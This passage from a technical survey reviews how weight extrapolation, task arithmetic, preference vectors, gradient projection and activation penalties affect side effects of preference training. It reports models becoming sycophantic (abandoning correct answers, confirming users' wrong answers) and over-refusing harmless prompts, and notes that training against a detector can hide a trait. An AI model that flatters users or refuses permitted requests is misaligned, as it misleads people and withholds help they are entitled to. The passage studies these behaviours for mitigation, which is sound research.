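- Two SFT models with different base models produced one that easily collapsed.
- Two SFT models with the same base model, an earlier and a later release of OpenChat, brought no benefit.
- Two releases of Google's Gemma 7B chat model, both trained with RLHF, brought no benefit either.

The first failure occurs even though SFT turns a base model into a far better assistant. Zheng and colleagues suggest that extrapolation also amplifies the format that SFT teaches, and that too much of this can break the model. In the derivation, whether extrapolation helps depends on the slope of the reward at $\theta_1$, not on the improvement between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. If reward peaks 80% of the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, the second checkpoint can be much better than the first, but extrapolation will still lower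 the reward.

In the other three cases, $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between two models that may have followed separate training paths. Even if both models are good, reward need not rise along the line that joins them. By the same reasoning, a side effect that differs between two unrelated models need not keep growing beyond the second one.

### Changing the strength while the model writes

A developer can also extrapolate a model's output probabilities and leave the weights alone. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows how to do this without retraining. If $\pi_b$ is the ideal model at tilt strength $b$, the ratio $\pi_b/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is proportional to $e^{br}$. Raising it to a power $s$ therefore multiplies the tilt strength by $s$:

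$$\pi_{sb}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_b(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{s}.$$

Setting $s=0$ gives the SFT model, $s=1$ gives the trained model, and $s=2$ gives the model that ideal training would have produced with half the KL coefficient. In practice the method mixes the two models' logits, the scores that determine each next token's probability. This only approximates the formula, because the formula applies to whole answers.

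In the earlier worked example, applying $s=2$ to the $b=1$ model would give the agreement rates listed for $b=2$, which are higher on some prompts and lower on others. But real training doesn't reach the ideal model, so the ratio also contains whatever else the model learned. In Park and colleagues' DPO models, that included a link with length, which a larger $s$ would also amplify.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed to write an answer, and instead trains a single model to imitate the mixed probabilities, including mixtures beyond the trained model. *Logit Grafting* adds the logit difference between a small post-trained model and its base version to the logits of a larger model. The paper proves that this too gives the exact solution of a KL-regularized reward objective, so the size of the added difference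 can be interpreted as a reward strength.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has proposed amplifying the logit difference to look for side effects. Suppose post-training raises the probability of some bad behaviour from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. A tester would need thousands of samples to see it once. If the behaviour depends on a single token, amplification with α = 1 multiplies its odds by another 100, so it appears about once in 100 samples. A developer could search for new kinds of sycophancy this way, although the amplified model may also do things that the real model would almost never do.

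Weight and logit extrapolation are equivalent if logits change in proportion to the weights. Weight extrapolation would then change the effective KL strength with little extra compute, since only one model runs at decoding time. The next experiments test to what extent the two are equivalent.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning checkpoints

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training. For more than 70% of the weights, the line explained over 70% of the variation. In supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the typical figure was about 40%. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also moved in nearly straight lines during RLVR.

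They attribute this to noise in the reward. A correct final answer rewards every token before it, including mistakes, so most of the signal's detail cancels out and only the most frequent patterns keep moving the weights. Adding moderate noise to supervised training made its path straighter, as this explanation predicts.

A straight path suggests the first-order argument can hold over a long distance, but not indefinitely. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the weights at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked at a predicted step of about 900, or α = 2, and then fell. They attribute the decline to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with α.

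Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such errors with RELEX, a method described in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. RELEX finds the single direction in which each weight matrix moved most during early training, fits a line to the movement along it and discards movement in other directions. They extrapolated from the first 15% of training to the end, or from the first 20% for the largest model. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

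| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| Weight extrapolation between two checkpoints | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Full training | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

ExPO recovered most of the gain from full training, and RELEX recovered nearly all of it, which suggests that noise in $\Delta\theta$ limits how well plain extrapolation works. Logit extrapolation did worst on all three models, so it isn't interchangeable with weight extrapolation in practice. Wang and colleagues got better results with logit extrapolation, averaging 46.7% against 44.8% for standard training, possibly because they used different models and checkpoints.

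These findings may not carry over to preference optimization. Both teams studied rewards for verifiably correct answers, and neither tested whether the weights follow a straight path during DPO. They also measured success by accuracy, mainly in mathematics and less often in coding, so we can't tell from their results whether the extrapolated models also became wordier or more agreeable. Removing noise would reduce a side effect only if that effect were part of the noise. If longer answers came from the main direction of training, RELEX would preserve them.

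### Extrapolation compared with longer training

Extrapolation keeps moving the weights in one fixed direction, while further training recomputes the direction at every step. In DPO, the gradient from a preference pair shrinks once the model has learned that pair, so later training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. Extrapolation with α = 0.5 instead increases the margin on every pair by roughly half, including those the model has already learned.

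Easily learned features may therefore grow more under extrapolation. If length is one of them, an extrapolated model should write longer responses than a model that reached the same reward through longer training. Consistent with this, the extrapolated 20% model led the fully trained model by 8.0 points in raw win rate but by only 4.0 after length control. However, the extrapolated model had also reached a higher reward, so this isn't a comparison at equal quality.

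Training can also correct its own side effects if the data penalizes them. If a model starts refusing harmless requests, preference pairs in which the chosen answer is helpful push harder against refusal. During extrapolation, the only possible correction is changing α, which can't reduce one trait without reducing the others.

Longer training can also change the direction for the worse. According to Zheng and colleagues, a short run followed by extrapolation works well because training stops before the model has learned too many shortcuts. They also tried training the 20% model a little further instead of extrapolating. Training on the 1,000 preference pairs set aside for choosing α raised its reward from 4.37 to 4.46, whereas ExPO raised it to 6.08. But 1,000 pairs is a small addition to the roughly 12,000 the model had already seen.

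Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches by alternating real training with extrapolation. In each cycle, they trained for 20 real steps and then extrapolated 100 more. Their model needed 180 real steps to match the accuracy that standard training reached after 1,100. The real steps correct errors that lower the reward, so they would not correct a drift towards longer or more agreeable answers if the reward favoured such answers.

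### Sycophancy and over-refusal

Zheng, Wang, Wei and their colleagues report rewards, win rates and benchmark accuracy for their weight extrapolation experiments, but not sycophancy or over-refusal. By the first-order argument, if either trait changes linearly along the line through the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints, extrapolating with α = 0.5 adds half of the original change again.

In Blank and colleagues' flip test, this extrapolation would make Olmo 3 more sycophantic, raising its rate from 31.6% after DPO to about 41%, and Tülu 3 less sycophantic, lowering its rate from 7.0% to about 5%. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions should increase, however, because it rose during preference training.

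Extrapolation could keep raising over-refusal even when attack success has little room left to fall. For Zhang and colleagues' Llama model after full safety training, extrapolating with α = 0.5 would raise over-refusal from 16.3% to about 18%, while attack success could fall by at most 2.3 points, to zero.

These predictions are rough, since rates level off near 0% and 100% and two checkpoints aren't enough to detect a curve. They are easy to test, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are public. A researcher could measure flips, opinion agreement and over-refusal at several values of α without training anything. Including values below zero would show whether each trait changes linearly between the two checkpoints.

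## Can wanted and unwanted changes be separated in the weights?

Researchers have separated wanted from unwanted changes in a few cases. In the clearest one, adding a penalty to DPO kept Olmo 3's flip rate close to the SFT checkpoint's and preserved most of the usual gains from the preference data. Editing the weights after training has given more mixed results, and few of those experiments measured sycophancy, length or over-refusal.

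### What counts as separation

An edit separates the two kinds of change if it lowers the unwanted trait and keeps the wanted gains. It should also work on prompts not used to design it, and at strengths other than the one that scored best during tuning.

Shrinking the whole update is a simple baseline for judging other edits. If flips and benchmark scores both change linearly between Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints, moving the weights halfway back to SFT would lower the flip rate from 31.6% to 22% but also halve the benchmark gains. A more elaborate edit separates wanted from unwanted changes only if it keeps more of those gains at the same flip rate.

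Researchers look for such edits in both the weights and the activations. A weight direction has one number for every weight, often billions, and adding it changes the model permanently. An activation direction is usually only a few thousand numbers, one for each coordinate of the network's internal state at some layer, and it affects the model only while it is being applied. For example, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) adds a multiple of a sycophancy direction to the activations.

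Steering by adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as changing a single bias term in the network, so it is a very restricted weight edit. A general weight difference can also change how the layers respond to different prompts, which may be necessary to reduce over-refusal.

### Arithmetic with overlapping directions

In task arithmetic, a task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its starting weights. Adding this vector to a model's weights should strengthen the fine-tuned behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken that behaviour. For preference optimization, the task vector is the weight difference $\Delta\theta$.

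Suppose a model has only two weights. A small step $\Delta$ changes answer quality by $q\cdot\Delta$ and sycophancy by $s\cdot\Delta$, with $q=(1,0)$ and $s=(0.6,0.8)$. The directions $q$ and $s$ overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. Preference optimization moves the weights by $\Delta\theta=(3,1)$, which raises quality by 3 and sycophancy by 2.6.

Suppose also that training a second model to be sycophantic produces exactly the vector $s$. Subtracting $2.6s$ from the preference-trained model leaves an update of $(1.44,-1.08)$. This returns sycophancy to its starting level but reduces the quality gain from 3 to 1.44.

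This is still better than shrinking $\Delta\theta$, which can't remove all the added sycophancy without also removing the whole quality gain. Multiplying the edited update by 2.08 restores the full quality gain with no added sycophancy, but the step is longer, with a norm of 3.75 instead of 3.16.

If the quality and sycophancy directions have a cosine of $c$, the best step that leaves sycophancy unchanged improves quality by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as much as the best unrestricted step of the same length. That is 80% for a cosine of 0.6 and 31% for 0.95. Separation is therefore possible unless the directions are parallel, but overlap means that longer steps are needed for the same quality gain, and the linear approximation is less reliable over longer steps.

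### Subtracting a model trained on reversed preferences

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, applied task arithmetic to DPO. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Starting from one SFT checkpoint, they trained a model on the helpfulness preferences and another on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The difference between these two models is the preference vector for helpfulness, $v_{\text{help}}$. They built $v_{\text{harmless}}$ the same way and combined the two:

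$$\theta=\theta_0+\eta_1 v_{\text{help}}+\eta_2 v_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Subtracting the reversed model removes changes that both runs made regardless of the labels, such as adapting to the dataset's style. These shared changes were fairly large. Across three base models, the cosine between a model's update and its reversed counterpart's ranged from −0.47 to −0.71, where −1 means exact opposites. If the two updates have equal norms, between 14% and 27% of each one's squared norm is shared.

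The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with both strengths set to 1. Reward models produced the first two scores, where higher is better. GPT-4o scored refusal on 817 ordinary TruthfulQA questions from 0 to 1.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on one dataset that puts safety first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| Safe-RLHF, which limits harm during reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 5.44 | 0.21 |
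| Reward Soup, which averages two RLHF models | 1.81 | 5.57 | 0.19 |
| Preference vectors from DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 0.10 |
| Preference vectors from PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 0.70 |

The DPO vectors made the model more helpful but less harmless than the two RLHF methods did, with about half as much refusal. Compared with ordinary DPO, they greatly improved harmlessness and added only a little refusal. These refusal results come from TruthfulQA, whose questions don't resemble dangerous requests, so a test such as XSTest could show more over-refusal.

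Models with the PPO vectors had the best reward scores for helpfulness and harmlessness but refused most ordinary questions. A developer who looked only at those two scores would have chosen the PPO vectors.

These PPO preference vectors also varied a lot across random seeds, with cosines of only 0.21 to 0.26. Each PPO model moved in a similar direction across seeds (cosines of 0.87 to 0.93). The models trained for and against a preference had probably moved in much the same direction, so subtracting one from the other left mostly noise. The DPO vectors were almost identical across seeds.

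Liang and colleagues tested strengths from −1 to 1.5. Between −1 and 1, helpfulness and harmlessness moved smoothly in the intended directions. A finer sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, and the scores peaked near 1. Accuracy on a common-sense benchmark held up at moderate strengths.

They also compared the full vectors with the updates from the normally labelled models alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full vectors raised helpfulness from 1.45 to 2.00 and harmlessness from 1.27 to 3.25. This is weaker evidence for subtracting the reversed model than it seems, because the full vector is also a much larger step. With a cosine near −0.7 between the two updates, it is more than 1.8 times as long as either. Scaling the full vector and the normal update to the same length would make the comparison fairer.

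The researchers suggest that negative strengths could be useful for traits such as verbosity, but they did not test this. One could build a length vector by training one model to prefer the longer answer in each pair and another to prefer the shorter one. Unlike a length penalty during training, the vector would let a developer adjust length after training. Shortening answers this way might also remove useful detail, so a test would need to measure completeness as well as token count.

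Fierro and Roger (2025) applied a similar contrast to sycophancy in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned one model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then added or subtracted the difference between their weights. This often carried over to new kinds of prompts better than activation steering did, before either method harmed general abilities. It could also reduce sycophancy a model had picked up while learning another task, without losing the gains on that task. The weight differences came from small fine-tuning runs designed to produce the behaviour, so these results don't establish that the same subtraction would work on a large preference update.

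### Scaling helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Uniform extrapolation has one factor for the whole update. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, gives each objective its own. The method has three steps:

1. Train one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness with DPO, both from the same SFT checkpoint.
2. Average their weights, using weights $\lambda_i$ that set the balance between the objectives.
3. Add further multiples $\mu_i$ of the two task vectors $\Delta_i$.

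If the $\lambda_i$ sum to one, the result simplifies to

$$\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\sum_i(\lambda_i+\mu_i)\,\Delta_i.$$

For example, with $\lambda=(0.5,0.5)$ and $\mu=(0.8,0.3)$, the final model contains 1.3 times the helpfulness update and 0.8 times the harmlessness update. The justification is the same first-order argument as for ExPO, applied to each reward separately.

Liu trained on BeaverTails, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, set aside 1,000 of its prompts for tuning, and tested on other prompt sets. In the Llama 3 8B results below, each cell gives a helpfulness reward (higher is better), then a harm score (lower is better).

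| Model | Koala | Vicuna | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.05 / −8.69 | 2.58 / −14.84 | 1.01 / −7.52 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 4.71 / −9.68 | 5.99 / −15.60 | 5.74 / −7.57 |
| DPO for harmlessness | 3.59 / −9.78 | 4.09 / −15.36 | 3.10 / −10.66 |
| Average of the two | 4.32 / −9.63 | 4.69 / −15.52 | 4.22 / −8.70 |
| PEO | 11.64 / −11.15 | 12.78 / −14.95 | 14.58 / −11.44 |

PEO's helpfulness reward was more than double the best DPO model's on all three prompt sets. It also had the lowest harm scores on Koala and HH, but on Vicuna its harm score was slightly worse than every DPO model's.

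The size of the reward gains is a reason for caution because the reward and harm models come from the same project as the training data and may have learned some of the same biases, such as overrating long answers. Length-controlled win rates and refusal rates on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would be better evidence that PEO avoids side effects.

How independently the two objectives can be adjusted also seems to depend on the prompts. DPO for helpfulness lowered the harm score on Koala almost as much as DPO for harmlessness, but hardly changed it on HH, which includes many harmful requests. On everyday prompts, the two factors may therefore control nearly the same behaviour.

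### Why plain reversal can break a model

If a task vector contains a preference, subtracting it should reverse that preference. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, tested this on 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They fine-tuned the models to choose between two actions in dilemmas where two values conflict, such as honesty and justice. When they subtracted a task vector from the base model, the result was invalid and garbled output.

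The base models had mostly picked whichever option came first. Fine-tuning taught them to answer the question properly as well as which value to prefer, so reversing the whole vector undid both. Agarwal and Choudhury therefore estimated the instruction-following part separately. They took two models trained on opposite preferences and averaged their task vectors, so that the preferences should roughly cancel. Calling this average $u$, they removed the part of the original vector $\Delta$ that points along it:

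$$\Delta_{\text{pref}}=\Delta-\frac{\Delta\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u,\qquad \theta_{\text{reversed}}=\theta_0+\gamma_1 u-\gamma_2\Delta_{\text{pref}}.$$

They chose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ on a development set, searching values up to 3 for $\gamma_1$ and up to 2 for $\gamma_2$. The best values were moderate, about 0.3 to 0.8 for $\gamma_1$ and 0.3 to 0.7 for $\gamma_2$.

The reversal now worked. The larger model kept at least 97% of the accuracy of a model fine-tuned directly on the reversed preference, except on one pair of values in Hindi, where it kept about 85%. The smaller model kept at least 93% on one pair of values and at least 80% on the other two. Results were similar on a small set of human-written dilemmas.

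The separation clearly worked, but on a very narrow behaviour. The models answered with a single letter, so the experiment couldn't detect side effects on longer answers. It also needed a pair of models trained in opposite directions, which developers don't normally have for sycophancy.

Preference optimization starts from a model that already follows instructions, so simply reversing its update should do less damage. This may be one reason Liang and colleagues could use strengths as low as −1. They also computed their vectors from opposed models, which cancels much of what the two runs learned in common.

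Agarwal and Choudhury then tried to combine a vector for preferring honesty to justice with one for preferring justice to autonomy, to produce a preference for honesty over autonomy. The resulting models performed almost at random. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with angles above 80°. Vectors for related preferences may therefore have little in common, so a vector that stops a model from abandoning correct answers might not reduce flattery or agreement with a user's opinions.

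### Removing what a task vector shares with others

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) split an unwanted task vector by comparing it with a pool of others, then subtract only the part unique to it. This doesn't require training opposed models.

At each layer, a task vector is a matrix $W_i$. Its singular value decomposition $W_i=U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$ gives the directions in which it changes the layer's output, and $P_i=U_iU_i^\top$ projects onto them. For two task vectors, the eigenvalues of $P_1P_2$ are the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. An eigenvalue of 1 means both vectors change the output in exactly the same direction, and 0 means a direction belongs to only one of them. The researchers treat directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 (angles below about 23°) as shared. Subtracting the shared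 part from $W_i$ leaves the unique part.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on toxic text and comparing its task vector with those of seven other models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman history. The table compares subtracting the whole vector with subtracting only its unique part. The last column shows the average score on four general benchmarks.

| Edit | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | General benchmarks |
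|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Subtract the whole vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Subtract the unique part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |

Subtracting only the unique part removed more toxicity and reduced general ability less. Toxicity kept falling as the researchers subtracted larger multiples of it, but beyond a certain strength, scores on general benchmarks fell too. These scores fell more slowly when the researchers used more task vectors to identify the shared part. They fell faster when the eigenvalue threshold was too high, because shared directions were then treated as unique.

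None of this involved preference-trained updates, and applying it to sycophancy would require a difficult choice about which vectors to include in the pool. If the pool covered only factual subjects, the unique part of a sycophancy vector could still include politeness and willingness to accept valid corrections. Adding a helpfulness vector to the pool would protect whatever it shares with the sycophancy vector, including any part that causes unwanted agreement. The split doesn't distinguish the shared changes a developer wants from the ones they don't.

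Full fine-tuning also poses a problem because it may change every direction of a layer a little. The projection $P_i$ can then cover the whole output space, so everything counts as shared. Avoiding this would require discarding the smaller singular values first, which introduces another threshold.

### How much the weight changes overlap

Liang and colleagues found cosines of 0.34 to 0.40 between the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. This overlap is substantial, since two random vectors with a million coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.001. Some of the overlap may come from the data, because both vectors came from the same prompts and answers. The researchers see the moderate overlap as one reason strengthening either vector rarely harmed the other.

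Conflicts became clearer when they added more preferences to Llama 3.2 3B. They trained one vector for emotionally supportive counselling and one for honesty, which here mainly means admitting uncertainty, then added them to the first two:

| Vectors added | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same plus support | 6.49 | −1.86 |
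| The same plus honesty | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Each of the two new vectors, when added alone, lowered the model's score on the other vector's trait. The support vector made the model less honest than the SFT checkpoint, which is a concern because validating users' feelings can turn into social sycophancy. But adding both vectors raised the model's scores on both traits well above their starting levels. A measure of interference between the vectors' main directions rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with all four.

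Behavioural tests at several update strengths are better evidence of whether two changes are separable than the cosine between the updates, which is not enough on its own. Suppose one update makes a model refuse more by changing layer 10 and another does so by changing layer 20. The updates are perpendicular because they change different weights, yet both increase refusal. Conversely, two overlapping updates may affect a trait differently because they differ mainly in a few weights that determine it.

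### Activation directions can also mix traits

An activation direction takes less compute to find than a weight direction. A common method averages a model's activations on sycophantic answers and subtracts the average on non-sycophantic ones. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that if the two sets contain different answers, the direction may also represent the answers themselves. The paper instead keeps the answer fixed and compares prompts with and without the user's stated belief. The resulting direction represents the belief in the prompt rather than the model giving in to it, but it is useful for detecting when to intervene.

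Another problem is that features meant to track sycophancy may capture differences in style, such as verbosity, politeness or positivity. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) discusses this concern and concludes that its own features do track sycophancy. On 50 scenarios, steering with them gave an average social sycophancy score of 0.33, compared with 0.43 for an earlier kind of direction. The best system prompt also scored 0.33, so steering had no advantage over prompting on this measure.

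Directions that weren't extracted to target sycophancy can also reduce it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for critical roles. Sycophancy fell as the steering strength rose to the value chosen in tuning, but not steadily over the full range of strengths. If the vectors reduce sycophancy by making a model act like a critic, they may also make it more critical when the user is right.

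A direction that reliably changes a behaviour may not be how the model normally produces it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. For refusal, they disabled a set of connections that feed the refusal direction, then restored only the activation's value along that direction. This recovered 94% of the lost tendency to refuse, so those connections seem to affect refusal mostly through that direction.

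Sycophancy was more diffuse. Steering along a sycophancy direction cut the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. But when the researchers compared the model under a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic instruction, swapping only the activation's value along that direction accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour. Most of the instruction's effect must therefore have come through other parts of the activations. The experiment tested sycophancy induced by an instruction, so sycophancy learned from preference data could have a different structure.

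### Projecting gradients during training

Developers can also try to keep changes apart while the model is learning. Chen and colleagues, who had found that gradients from harmful prompts align more with refusing a harmless lookalike than with answering it, proposed a method called GOAL. They first collect gradients from harmful prompts paired with refusals. The ten main directions of these gradients form a refusal subspace. Whenever a lookalike with a helpful answer contributes a gradient $g$, they remove the part inside that subspace:

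$$\tilde g=(I-P)\,g,$$

where $P$ projects onto the refusal subspace. Gradients from harmful and ordinary prompts stay as they are.

A small enough projected step still reduces the loss on the lookalike, as long as some of the lookalike's gradient lies outside the refusal subspace. Suppose the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the first coordinate is the refusal subspace. With learning rate $\eta$, an ordinary step lowers the loss by about $25\eta$ and a projected step by about $16\eta$. Projection therefore reduces the loss on each lookalike more slowly but interacts less with refusal training.

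Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which way the removed part points. Following it would reinforce refusal if it points the same way as the harmful-prompt gradients. If it points the opposite way, removing it protects refusals of harmful prompts but slows the correction of over-refusal.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 lookalikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The full method also trains the models to represent harmful prompts and lookalikes differently. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts answered on OKTest, then on CoCoNot. The training data included no examples from either benchmark.

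| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 64% / 77% | 75% / 81% | 85% / 86% | 87% / 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 76% / 72% | 92% / 88% | 94% / 89% | 97% / 90% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% / 68% | 94% / 85% | 94% / 86% | 97% / 89% |

Every fine-tuned version responded safely to 95–97% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, so the models answered more harmless prompts without becoming much less safe. Projection alone made a large difference only for Gemma. In the Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning with correctly answered lookalikes.

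The results also depended on which layers were trained. For Llama 2 7B, training only layers 12 to 22 let the model answer 97% of OKTest prompts, about the same as training every layer. Training only the first 11 layers gave 90%, and training only the last 10 gave 81%. This suggests that a developer can correct over-refusal by changing only some layers, although it doesn't establish that over-refusal is confined to those layers. The starting models had already gone through preference training, but the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so projection might work differently with DPO gradients.

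In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested gradient projection on sycophancy. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine.

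To prevent this, the researchers used a small set of examples in which the assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. Of the seven methods they compared, removing the part of each mathematics gradient that lies along the gradients from these corrections gave the best combination of mathematical ability and low sycophancy. However, the confidence intervals were wide even with six training seeds. The corrections protected mainly against mistakes on related topics. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on greatest common divisor problems, so the method may not carry over well to new kinds of prompt.

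The comparison also included Safe LoRA, which assumes that safety occupies a distinct weight subspace. It takes the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's weights, then projects new updates onto a subspace derived from that difference. The method performed poorly on sycophancy. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the difference represents traits such as refusal well but may also contain extra sycophancy from post-training, in which case a subspace built from it couldn't filter that sycophancy out.

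### Penalizing reliance on sycophancy during DPO

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, come closest to separating wanted from unwanted changes in a preference-trained model. They used the Olmo 3 preference data that had raised the flip rate in Blank and colleagues' experiments unchanged, but modified the loss so that DPO couldn't rely on a sycophancy direction to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

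They computed the direction $v$ from the SFT checkpoint's activations. Their most successful penalty multiplies two quantities, the activation's value along $v$ and the sensitivity of the preference margin $m$ to changes along $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\rho\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\langle z,v\rangle\,\langle\nabla_z m,v\rangle\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the margin doesn't depend on $v$, even when the model still represents sycophancy. DPO can then increase the margin only by using other features.

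At the best settings, the 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly the same flip rate as the SFT checkpoint while closely matching ordinary DPO on training loss and the average of six benchmarks. This passes the baseline test, since lowering the learning rate reduced both sycophancy and learning. Filtering the data, adjusting the reward and adding a training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour did no better than a lower learning rate. Adding the sycophancy direction to the activations during training gave a moderate improvement.

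Adjusting the strength $\rho$ traded off lower sycophancy against better benchmark scores. The method also worked on Olmo 2 13B and Olmo 3 32B, where a small search between 0.1 and 1 was enough to find a good value of $\rho$. Two other ways of measuring reliance on the same direction failed, so the result depends on the form of the penalty as well as on the direction.

The penalty may have worked partly because the sycophancy direction overlapped little with the average difference between activations on chosen and rejected answers (their cosine was below 0.1). In the two-weight example, a cosine that small would reduce the possible quality gain by less than 1%. But without the penalty, DPO still increased sycophancy on these data, so a small average overlap doesn't prevent a side effect.

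Fel and colleagues also found that most of the weight changes were in the few layers leading up to the penalized one. Copying five layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model appears to have achieved about 75% of the reduction in sycophancy. The correction can therefore be a fairly local weight edit, although the researchers had to train a second model to find it.

The original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy during training, but a newly fitted linear detector still worked perfectly. This is reassuring because training against a detector can leave a trait in the model while making the detector miss it.

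The flip test challenges only correct answers, so a model could score well by never changing its answers. Testing whether the penalized model still accepts valid corrections would show whether the penalty separated sycophancy from useful agreement.

The same study had a less favourable result for refusal. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers used an internal harmfulness direction as the only reward, with a KL penalty. Mistral 7B's harmfulness score on JailbreakBench fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered also fell, from 98% to 80%. On XSTest prompts not used to choose the checkpoint, that share fell from 91% to 67%. DPO on preferences about harmfulness lowered the harmfulness score less, to 0.25, but the model still answered 92% of the safe prompts in the first set and 91% in the second.

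The two objectives may explain more of this contrast than the directions do. In the sycophancy experiment, the preference data still rewarded better answers, while the penalty blocked one way of earning that reward. In the harmfulness experiment, nothing in the reward favoured answering a safe request, so refusing more often barely reduced the model's reward.
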